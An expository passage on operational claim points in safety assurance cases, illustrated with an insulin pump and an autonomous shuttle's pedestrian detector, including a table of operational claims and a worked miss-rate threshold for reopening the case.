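Some conditions can change without anyone touching the detector. The lens gets scratched, a new nursery opens beside the route, or a driver takes the shuttle out in snow. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) propose marking the places in the argument that depend on such conditions with an operational claim point. It looks like the assurance claim point of 2011, but it leads to an argument about how people use and maintain the system. Operators can then read the parts that concern them without studying the whole design.

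Authors would mostly put these marks on context and evidence. In one example, an insulin pump is safe for "routine use", and an operational claim point on that phrase leads to the claim that patients do use the pump this way. The evidence for this claim is written procedures and audits in hospitals, and parent training and a check every three months for children at home. Much of this evidence does not exist when the designers write the case, so they record what the operators will have to collect.

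The shuttle's case might have four operational claim points:

| Where the mark goes | Claim about operation | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| The operating domain, which excludes snow | The shuttle does not run in snow | Weather records and trip log |
| The final test report | The camera is as clean and well aligned as it was in the test | Daily check against a fixed target |
| The side claim that the test represents the route | The mix of people, light and weather remains close to the mix in the test | Monthly counts |
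| The claim about the miss rate | The detector still misses at most 1 in 1,000 people | Misses found in use |

The last row needs special equipment, because a detector that misses someone leaves no record of the miss. The team could leave the laser scanner on the shuttle after filming, and have someone check the video whenever the scanner records an object that the detector did not report.

The team should also decide in advance how many misses will reopen the case. At 200 encounters a day, the shuttle has about 6,000 a month. Suppose seven misses in a month would reopen the case. A detector that misses 1 person in 2,000 would reach seven in only about 3% of months, so false alarms would be rare. A detector that had deteriorated to 1 miss in 500 would reach seven in about 95% of months. A detector exactly at the permitted miss rate would reach seven in about 39% of months, so the team should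 also add up the counts over several months.

When the count reaches seven, the team has to find out which claim has failed. Hawkins points out that counter-evidence may require restricting or even halting operation during the investigation. The shuttle could run at walking pace with an attendant, or stop at dusk if most of the misses happened then. If the team decides that the case still holds, it should write down why, and someone outside the team should review that decision.
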